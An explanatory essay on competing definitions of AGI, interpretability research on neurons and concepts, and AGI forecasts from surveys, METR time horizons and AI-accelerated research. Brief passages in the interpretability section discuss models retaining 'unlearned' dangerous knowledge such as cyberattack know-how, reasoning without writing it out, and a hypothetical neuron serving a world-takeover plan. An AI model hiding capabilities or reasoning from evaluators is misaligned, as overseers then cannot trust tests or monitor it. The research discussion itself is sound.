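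Much of the argument about whether AGI has arrived is over which definition to use, and a more capable model can't settle that, so Huxiu is wrong to treat the continuing argument as proof that AGI hasn't arrived. Three days after Astra's launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that it had. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang had said much the same in the spring, when, according to Semafor, the best models were scoring below 1% on the third version of ARC-AGI, so he can't have been using Chollet's definition.

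### The case that AGI is already here

In a comment in *Nature* in early 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argue that current AI meets a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Any exact threshold would be arbitrary, they say, but people can recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. People judge whether others understand from their conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads. Chen and his colleagues want the same standard for machines, and think current models have already given more evidence than anyone demands of a person.

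Their reply to the objection from learning shows how far apart the two kinds of definition are. The objection is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a year. But if both sat down to a game that neither had seen before, most people would bet on the one who had needed only a year, and the ability to learn that they would be betting on is what Chollet means by intelligence. The chess example illustrates a behavioural definition but gives no reason to adopt it. Elisa Freschi, one of the philosophers who responded on Daily Nous, thought it also understated the gap, since an infant encounters far less language than a model does in training.

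Maudlin's response relied partly on Block's table, which is an impossible machine, but he also made a point that doesn't depend on it. When people infer intelligence from someone's behaviour, they already know that a human brain produced it without help from a phone. Similarly, a shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but should look more closely after hearing that a nearby workshop makes convincing fakes. It is then sensible, rather than biased, for people to treat machines differently because of what they know about them.

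This seems right, and it weakens the demand for a single standard, but it doesn't show that the models fail. Knowledge of how a system works can also count in its favour. Cameron Buckner, another philosopher in the discussion, pointed to experiments that alter a model's internal activity and find processing that resembles an algorithm. Maudlin also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

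Two other replies concern the definition itself. Daniel Story pointed out that Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues measure machines against human tasks, yet accuse critics of anthropocentric bias for saying that some of those tasks need a body. Will Conner thought general intelligence might require forming and pursuing new goals in new situations. Chen and his colleagues argue in their comment that intelligence doesn't need autonomy, because an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent. The definition in OpenAI's charter would exclude such an Oracle because it requires "highly autonomous systems".

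## How these definitions differ from structural ones

Block argued that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Under a structural definition, intelligence depends on whether the system has the right internal organisation, usually that of a human brain. A functional definition is also based on more than output, but it doesn't require any particular machinery.

### The brain as the standard

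Wang quotes an extreme version of the structural view from the neuroscientists George Reeke and Gerald Edelman, who wrote in 1988 that the ultimate goals of AI and neuroscience "are quite similar". By this standard, a project that simulates the brain counts as AI, but today's artificial neural networks do not, because their designers borrowed only loosely from biology.

The brain is the only thing that everyone agrees produces intelligence, which is a good argument for copying it. An engineer who copies the whole brain avoids the risk of unknowingly leaving out something essential, which a definition based on learning may do. A structural definition also handles two cases that are difficult for other definitions. It counts Henry Molaison as intelligent because he still had most of a human brain, even though he could form almost no lasting memories, and it excludes Block's lookup table because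 the table has nothing like a brain.

In practice nobody can copy every detail of a brain, so someone has to decide whether to simulate every molecule, every electrical pulse, or only the average activity of groups of cells. The blood vessels probably don't matter much, but the exact timing of the pulses might. Choosing which details to keep requires a theory of how the brain produces intelligence, which copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

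A perfect copy of the brain might not behave intelligently either. Wang points out that human behaviour also depends on the body and on experience. A simulated newborn's brain that received no input would never learn a language, however accurate the simulation.

### Searle's causal powers

The philosopher John Searle thought that even a complete simulation of a brain would not by itself produce understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined sitting in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, which identify the symbols only by their shapes, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle knew no Chinese, so he would understand neither the questions nor his answers. Yet he would be doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so he concluded that running a program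 cannot be enough for understanding.

Some critics replied that the program might simulate the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle then imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes that matched those neurons one for one. The man still wouldn't understand Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the pipes did. In his view, the pipes would reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but not its causal powers, meaning whatever properties of the brain produce understanding.

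Others objected that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the symbols meant. Many of his critics still disagree, saying that a process running in someone's head might understand things that the person doesn't.

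Searle's view is hard to apply as a definition of intelligence. He required causal powers equivalent to the brain's but left it to science to discover what they are, so nobody can yet check a new machine for them.

Adding learning to Searle's Chinese room would not change his argument. If the rulebook also had instructions for writing new rules after each conversation, so that the answers improved, the room would satisfy Mitchell's definition of learning, but the man would still only be matching shapes. Searle was arguing about understanding, and he had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind. Someone can accept his argument and still call the room AI because it learns.

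### Flying like a bird

Wang objects to the brain standard mainly because it excludes every kind of intelligence except ours. He compares "to fly" with "to fly as a bird". Both are reasonable goals for an engineer, but an engineer who confuses them will reject many good designs, such as fixed-wing airliners, because they don't resemble a bird. Wang thinks that if it turned out that only an exact copy of the brain could be intelligent, the idea of AI would have been a mistake, and people should talk about brain modelling instead.

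This seems right as an objection to using the brain as a general standard, but it is much weaker against Searle. He allowed that Martians might have minds even though their heads contained different stuff, and that people might one day build a thinking machine. He denied only that running the right program would be enough to make a machine think. For some purposes, too, people do want a machine that works like a brain. A researcher who simulates a brain to study epilepsy would learn little from a machine that reasoned well by completely different means.

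The brain standard also ties general intelligence to features of the human brain that merely accompany it. Human brains have specialised machinery for walking, throwing stones and outwitting other people, because human ancestors needed it. A machine might have the general ability to learn without any of this machinery. It might also be general but rather weak. Nobody has observed that combination in nature, and the brain standard makes it easy to overlook.

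### A theory inside the definition

A broader problem with defining general intelligence by any mechanism is that it builds one explanation of intelligence into the definition. Any explanation has to account for people doing well at so many things for which they have no specific instinct. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

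Suppose a researcher defines general intelligence as a hierarchy of predictions in the brain's outer layer, and later experiments show that the brain doesn't work that way. By this definition, people would not be intelligent, even though they could still design dams. It would be more natural to say that the researcher was wrong about what makes people intelligent, but the definition rules that out.

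Sciences define some things by their structure. Chemists define gold as the element whose atoms have 79 protons, so a yellow metal without such atoms isn't gold, however similar it looks. But that definition came after a theory that explained why gold behaves as it does, and it is fruitful in Carnap's sense because the number of protons accounts for many of gold's other properties. No comparable theory exists for intelligence, so a structural definition seems premature now, though it could turn out to be the best one later.

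Functional definitions run some of the same risk. Learning is close to what needs explaining, since anyone can watch people learn. Concept extraction involves more theory, because it requires an account of what a concept is, and several accounts compete. Chollet's formula assumes even more, including that dividing by information is the right way to credit a learner.

### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes, who doubts that a frozen model can imitate a learner, works on what he calls brain-like AGI. He means a machine that can do what people do, such as found companies and invent new sciences over time, using the same general methods as the brain. Developers might build one by reverse engineering the brain or by reinventing its methods on their own. He expects these methods to be mainly a form of reinforcement learning combined with planning. He also expects the machine to learn quickly from little experience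 and to build on what it has learned over a lifetime.

Byrnes's definition falls between functional and structural definitions. It specifies how the machine learns, which a functional definition does not, but leaves open what the machine is made of and whether it contains anything like neurons. A developer who had never read a neuroscience paper could build such a machine. A language model that matched people on every test would not qualify if it learned by a different method.

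| Candidate | Brain simulation as the standard | Searle's causal powers | Brain-like AGI | Lasting learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer simulation of a whole human brain | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if it keeps learning |
| New software that uses the brain's learning methods | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A frozen language model used on its own | No | No | No | No |
| An intelligent alien with a very different brain | No | Possibly | Only if it learns as we do | Yes, if it keeps learning |

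Byrnes avoids part of the problem with mechanisms, because his label refers to whatever methods the brain turns out to use. If he is wrong about reinforcement learning, he would have to change his description of the category but not the category itself. But his definition still works only if brains have a main learning method that someone could separate from the rest of their biology.

Other researchers, writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, have looked for resemblances at the same middle level. They start from global workspace theory, which holds that many separate processes in the brain can read information from one shared workspace. They accept that a language model implements things differently from a brain, and look for the functional properties of a shared workspace in the model. A model could have those properties and still fail a strict structural definition.

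### Right answers from the wrong rule

To test concept extraction without looking inside a system, an examiner supplies some examples and then asks about new cases. The answers may not show which rule the system used, because two different rules can agree on every case in a test. Suppose the intended rule in a grid puzzle is "keep the shape inside the box", and the shape inside the box is also the smallest each time. A solver whose rule is "keep the smallest shape" will get full marks.

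Claas Beger and colleagues investigated this problem in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles like Chollet's that cover 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, or same and different. Besides completing the grid, each model had to state its rule in words. The researchers judged whether the rule was the intended one, a shortcut that happened to fit the examples, or wrong.

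On text versions of the puzzles, the best models matched people's accuracy, but they stated the intended rule much less often than people, and more of their rules were shortcuts. On image versions, the models' accuracy fell sharply, yet they often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and understated it with images.

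A stated rule is better evidence than a score, but it is still output. People can ride bicycles without being able to explain how they balance, and a model might solve a puzzle one way and then write down a different, plausible rule. What models write may also be becoming less informative. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

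An older example shows how an internal examination can help. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a map of the internal activity that an image-recognition network uses to tell woks from frying pans. Some of what the network had learned was reasonable, since woks are rounder and deeper, but it had also learned to associate woks with noodles. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture of a frying pan fooled the network 45% of the time. Testing the network's outputs could also have revealed this shortcut, but only if someone had thought to try noodles, and the researchers got that idea from the map.

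### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Lisa Schut and colleagues went further in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, published in PNAS in 2025. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. The researchers wanted to know whether it had concepts that strong human players lacked but could learn.

They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in its internal activity that separated the two. A direction is a list of numbers that weight each part of the activity. They kept a candidate concept only if it passed two tests. It had to be new, meaning that it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. It also had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of the network chose better moves after training on positions that illustrated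 the concept, when tested on other positions of the same kind.

Finally, the researchers had four grandmasters try some puzzles, study AlphaZero's moves in them, and then try new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, but four people is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this unusual style of puzzle. The teaching test with the weaker network is more convincing because the researchers could repeat it for many candidates.

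AlphaZero's patterns help another learner with unfamiliar positions, so they are reusable, which separates a concept from a stored answer. AlphaZero could not have copied these concepts from people, because it never saw a human game. It therefore seems to meet Benson-Tilsen's requirement that a mind should originate its concepts, at least in the narrow domain of chess, even though it does not much resemble a human brain.

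### The same picture from different networks

Two networks can give the same output and be very different inside. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley show this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) with small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and gives the colour at that point, so running it on every point produces the whole image.

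One group of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they found interesting and the site generated variations on them. Over many rounds, this produced pictures that nobody had set out to make, including a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks by the standard method to reproduce the same pictures, and the skulls looked virtually identical.

Changing the strength of single connections revealed the difference. In the Picbreeder network, one change could open and close the skull's mouth, and another could make it wink. In the conventionally trained network, similar changes mostly warped the image in ways with no obvious meaning. The second network contained the information needed to draw the skull, but the information about any one part was scattered and mixed with information about other parts.

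No test of the finished picture alone can tell these networks apart. But the Picbreeder network would be a much better starting point for drawing a second skull with its mouth open. It is reasonable to say that this network has something closer to a concept of a mouth, since the definition requires a grouping that can be reused. The reason for examining its internal organisation is functional rather than structural, because that organisation affects what the network could do next.

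No one knows how far this applies to large models. Kumar and colleagues worry that large models are disorganised in the same way, and that this makes them worse at creative work and continual learning. But a language model has to handle mouths in millions of sentences, which might push it towards better organisation than a network that draws a single skull and doesn't have to handle mouths in general.

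### Are neurons readable?

A neuron in an artificial network produces a number, called its activation, for each piece of input. For years researchers tried to learn what a neuron does by collecting the inputs that activate it most, and many neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron.

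Many researchers therefore stopped interpreting neurons directly and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the neurons' activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. But *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how features that had looked precise turned out to be vague, so one labelled "God" might respond to anything awe-inspiring, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

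In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who had helped make the case for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the other 2–4%.

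The most famous example of superposition was a neuron in an image model that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata suggests that other odd combinations arise as a neuron's role spreads during training. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

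These numbers depend heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. The comparison with earlier work is also inexact. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL, and that he now believes about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. *I Can See Everything* calls the work solid and important but warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

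More technical studies support a moderate version of the claim. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a model's activity in terms of neurons takes no more active parts than describing it in terms of a sparse autoencoder's features.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Using only that description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

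However, random text is an easy comparison. For a neuron described as detecting Colorado, passages about Utah would be a harder test, for the same reason that Winston taught his program with structures that were almost arches. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron that also responds, in rare cases, to tornadoes, and accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

### What a readable neuron shows

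In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for a question about the fourth Gospel, the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Judging the neuron only by its inputs would miss this shared effect, because the two questions seem unrelated.

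The neuron is readable, but that doesn't establish that the model has a concept of either John. The neuron groups cases by a name they happen to share. That can help the model choose a word, but it would be a poor basis for reasoning about software or the Bible. The model may have better concepts of both in other neurons or in patterns across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a researcher usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally have a recognisable connection with the fact.

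Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanation of a related technique, separates three things researchers need to show about an internal pattern: what it represents, that it helps cause the model's answer, and that the model uses it in different contexts. A clear label addresses only the first, and it can mislead, because sparse autoencoders have found readable features in networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Switching a neuron off can provide evidence for the second. The third, reuse, is the hardest to establish and matters most for a definition by concept extraction. Schut's teaching experiments come closest to testing reuse directly, because they required the concept to work in new positions.

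A description of a neuron that is accurate for everyday text may also be incomplete. In Nanda's deliberately absurd example, reported in the Hindustan Times article, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fired together with a representation of socks. testingthewaters (2026) makes a similar point in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* about the range of prompts researchers test, since people want interpretability partly to anticipate what models will do in unexpected situations. This seriously limits the neuron findings as a guide to what a model might do, but it matters less if the aim is only to show that the model has learned a particular concept. A few patterns whose effects are well understood could be enough for that. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in that direction, and Lindsey says it now gives less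 priority to explaining whole networks by breaking them into parts.

The findings are not evidence that language models resemble brains. UA.News' *Most mouse cortex neurons are versatile* describes a study of recordings from 43 areas of the mouse cortex, in which most neurons had no single narrow function. One cell might respond to both an object's colour and its shape, though cells in areas that process the senses were more specialised. If Cammarata is right, neurons in language models are more likely than those in mice to have a single narrow function, though the comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things. Someone who takes the brain as the standard would have to count this difference against the models. It doesn't matter under a functional definition, because a system can store a concept in one neuron or across a thousand.

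Examining a system's internals can also show that it has learned more than its answers suggest. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous information, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, then test whether it still answers questions on the subject correctly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that had gone through such "unlearning" and concluded that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. These models would fail a behavioural test of the knowledge, but they still have it by a definition based on what a system has learned, and a different prompt or a little more training might restore the correct answers.

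## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

A forecast of advanced AI has to be about a specific event, so that people can later check whether it happened. Under a behavioural definition, the event is usually a machine becoming able to do certain work. That might not count under a learning definition, because the machine may have needed special training for the work, and a structural definition would require a machine organised like a brain. Two people who agree about all the evidence can therefore forecast dates decades apart because they use different definitions.

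### A gap of 69 years

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

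Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap is more likely to come from the wording than from opinions about technology. "Task" suggests something short with a clear result, while "occupation" suggests years of dealing with colleagues and exceptions, which people largely learn to do on the job.

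The dates were also unstable, since a similar survey a year earlier had given 2060 and 2164. Both surveys predate AI agents that can do hours of work alone, so their dates are a poor guide to what will happen now. Some later forecasts come from individuals who explain their reasons at length, which makes it easier to see what event each is predicting.

### Benson-Tilsen and Demski

In their 2025 debate, Demski gave a probability of about 60% that AGI would arrive by 2030, while Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the AI companies' current work would lead to it by then at under 4%. They also used the term differently. Demski preferred to call the general-purpose models of 2025 "AGI" and to keep "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for a system that can do almost anything better than people. By those definitions, AGI had already arrived and the 60% was about ASI. For Benson-Tilsen, whether AGI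 is near depends on whether machines are about to originate ideas instead of copying them.

Demski began with a trend. GPT-1 wrote roughly like a primary school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. It would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped just at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from text that people wrote. Demski accepted this and offered a better argument, about how each new kind of training raises the limit on what a model can learn:

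- A model that only imitates text can at best do what people have written down in large amounts.
- Training on people's ratings raises the limit to people's ability to tell good answers from bad ones.
- Training on problems with checkable answers, which became prominent in September 2024, raises it to whatever a checker can verify, including things nobody can yet do.

Demski thought a model could eventually reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from combining what people already know. Even without induction, such a model would answer questions far better than any human expert.

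Benson-Tilsen's main objection was that success at tasks is weak evidence of the ability that matters. When a model does something impressive, people conclude that it is more intelligent than they had thought. They should also conclude that the task needs less intelligence than they had thought, a step Benson-Tilsen calls the missing update.

How much a passed test should raise an observer's estimate that a model can form new concepts depends on how often a model without that ability would pass. As a hypothetical example, suppose the estimate starts at 20% and a model with the ability would pass 90% of the time. If a model without it would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the estimate to 82%. But if human text already contains most of what the test requires, a model without the ability might pass 60% of the time, and then the same result raises the estimate only to 27%.

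Demski's evidence from *Connecting the Dots* did not persuade Benson-Tilsen, who answered, much as Atticus Wang and colleagues do, that the models had only attached a new name to something they already represented. Demski thought this resembled the "god of the gaps" argument, in which believers point to whatever science has not yet explained as evidence of God, since someone who keeps changing what counts as creativity may just be listing what machines have not done yet.

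They also disagreed about how much data learning requires. Demski had been impressed by the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a person encounters. Some of these models matched GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen asked why anyone should be impressed by a model so much worse than current ones. Demski answered that the budgets were tiny, and that the result disproved an earlier belief that networks of this type could not do even that well.

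Another participant in an earlier live discussion compared the debate to whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen could name a weakness and Demski could suggest a fix, but there would always be another weakness that nobody had thought of. Demski accepted the comparison but denied that it implied late forecast dates, because researchers can try again when they fail to improve a model, and they only need to fix enough for AI to take over the rest of the work.

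These exchanges reflect a disagreement about where the missing abilities would come from. Benson-Tilsen thinks general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas that nobody has yet had, and sees no evidence that researchers already have most of what is needed. Human text is unlikely to supply the missing ideas. Mathematicians, for example, publish finished proofs and leave out the false starts, so a model never sees how the discovery happened. Evolution also selected brains by how well they worked over whole lifetimes, while training mostly rewards a model for much shorter tasks. Without evidence about how many ideas are missing, Benson-Tilsen spreads the probability of general intelligence arriving over a long period.

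Demski replied that the same reasoning would have shown bridges to be a long way off when people were already building them. Both agreed that knowing whether current methods and data can reach the important ideas would be decisive. Training on checkable problems weakens Benson-Tilsen's point about false starts, because the model makes its own false starts and the checker rejects them. It weakens the point less for subjects that have no checker. Neither of them had direct evidence about how many ideas were missing, so both 60% and 4% seem too confident.

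### Patel's new employee

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, based his fairly late dates on his own experience with language models. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. They were decent at all of these tasks but did not get better. A model might pick up his preferences by the middle of a session, but it retained none of them in the next.

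Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then sending them away and passing notes on what went wrong to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He concluded that human workers are valuable mainly because they build up context and learn from their own mistakes. He expected that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

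In June 2025 he named two events and the year by which he thought each was as likely as not:

- By 2028, AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week.
- By 2032, AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand his audience as well as a human editor would.

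The first event is behavioural and the second is functional, and the same forecaster expects them four years apart. His forecast of a transformed economy depends mostly on the second, because copies of a model could then pool what each had learned in a different job.

Patel sounded somewhat more cautious in December 2025. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* defines AGI as the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which he expected within "the next decade or two". He thought companies would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level could take another five to ten years.

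Patel's new argument was that the companies were paying for training environments in which models could practise using a web browser or building a spreadsheet. This practice would be pointless if models were about to learn like people, who don't have to rehearse every program before starting a job. Patel described a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a particular kind of cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. He argued that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job is full of small tasks like this one.

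This is good evidence about what the companies expected in the short term. It's weaker evidence about what is possible, because even for a machine that learns well, practising common skills once, in training, could be more efficient than learning them on every job. Patel answers this objection by saying that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company.

### Does the missing ability matter?

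Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told Patel that companies could automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stalled, because data on each kind of job are easy to collect. He and his colleague Sholto Douglas treated a job as a list of trainable skills, and expected an agent to be able to do someone's taxes by the end of 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also replied to Patel in June 2025 and was less sceptical on many of these points.

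In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (August 2025), Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models, objected that language models need not learn the way people do. He argued that a model with enough context about a job, and good enough reasoning, would behave as if it had learned. He saw this as a problem of building better systems around models. His reply is sufficient under a behavioural definition if those systems work. If the definition requires lasting learning, the answer depends on whether the stored notes count as part of the system, which also decides whether a frozen model with a growing file counts as a learner.

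Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Patel's essay and gave roughly 2032 as his own median for dramatic change. But he denied that human learning is a different kind of process from reinforcement learning. In his view, a person at work notices that something went well or badly and adjusts. He thought models were worse at judging their own work and needed more examples to learn, but he saw these as differences of degree and believed both were shrinking.

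A co-author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development, replied differently. Patel expected AI to do the taxes at about the time the co-author expected it to outperform the best programmers. They disagreed seriously about when AI would learn on the job, which Patel expected by 2032 and the co-author by the end of 2028. The co-author argued that research would speed up once AI could do most of the programming, so an advance that seemed to belong in 2032 would arrive a few months after that point. Greenblatt also expected fully automated AI research before any model learned as efficiently as the best people.

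Patel found this implausible and compared it to a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make up for it in volume. He argued that an automated researcher would have to discover how to learn from experience, a problem people had failed to solve for decades, while lacking a learning ability that children have.

His comparison works only if finding a learning algorithm requires having one. That isn't obvious, since much AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and comparing scores, and a model can do all of these without remembering what it did last month. Benson-Tilsen's stronger objection was that AI might well speed up whatever the companies are doing, but most researchers never have one of the ideas that matter, and more spare time would not make such ideas come ten times as fast. Benson-Tilsen doubted that automation would more than double the speed of research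 that leads to AGI, and asked what good it would do to work three times faster on something else.

### Time horizons

Forecasters most often cite measurements from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Until early 2026, METR estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months.

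Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Horizons had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. An earlier post, *METR Time Horizons*, had found the same yearly growth and suggested a median of three years until AGI. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but growth had not slowed by November 2026.

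The trend gives a date only after someone has chosen which tasks count and how long they must be. Work inside companies gives a much lower starting point than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a horizon of around three hours for real research work. The table extends both starting points at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

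| Length of task that AI completes half the time | Starting from 27 hours | Starting from 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 2 months | 13 months |
| A working month (167 hours) | 9 months | 21 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 34 months |

The numbers in the right-hand column are calculations, not forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, because OpenAI's figures rose much more slowly between June and October than the trend implies. If that continues, every number in the column is too low. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same figures, mentions OpenAI's caveat that staff may give agents different tasks as the agents improve. If the new tasks are harder, the success rate will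 understate the progress.

Measurement errors affect forecasts less than this choice of tasks does. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that large would shift a forecast date by only about four months.

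It's much less clear that a one-year horizon would amount to AGI. METR (2026) warned that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. It also warned that reasonable people could extend the trend in quite different ways. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made a similar complaint in 2025 about readers who took the chart to mean that AI would replace most workers within five years. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for an employee. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones.

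The November update also included work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has an automatic checker, so these results fit Demski's account of the limits on training. They also somewhat support Benson-Tilsen's view.

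### Research at twice the speed

The most direct test of the reply to Patel came from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

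In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

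The true figure could be lower. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis. METR suggested that the 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

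METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that found an effect in the same direction as the main estimate. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much faster AI makes research as a whole.

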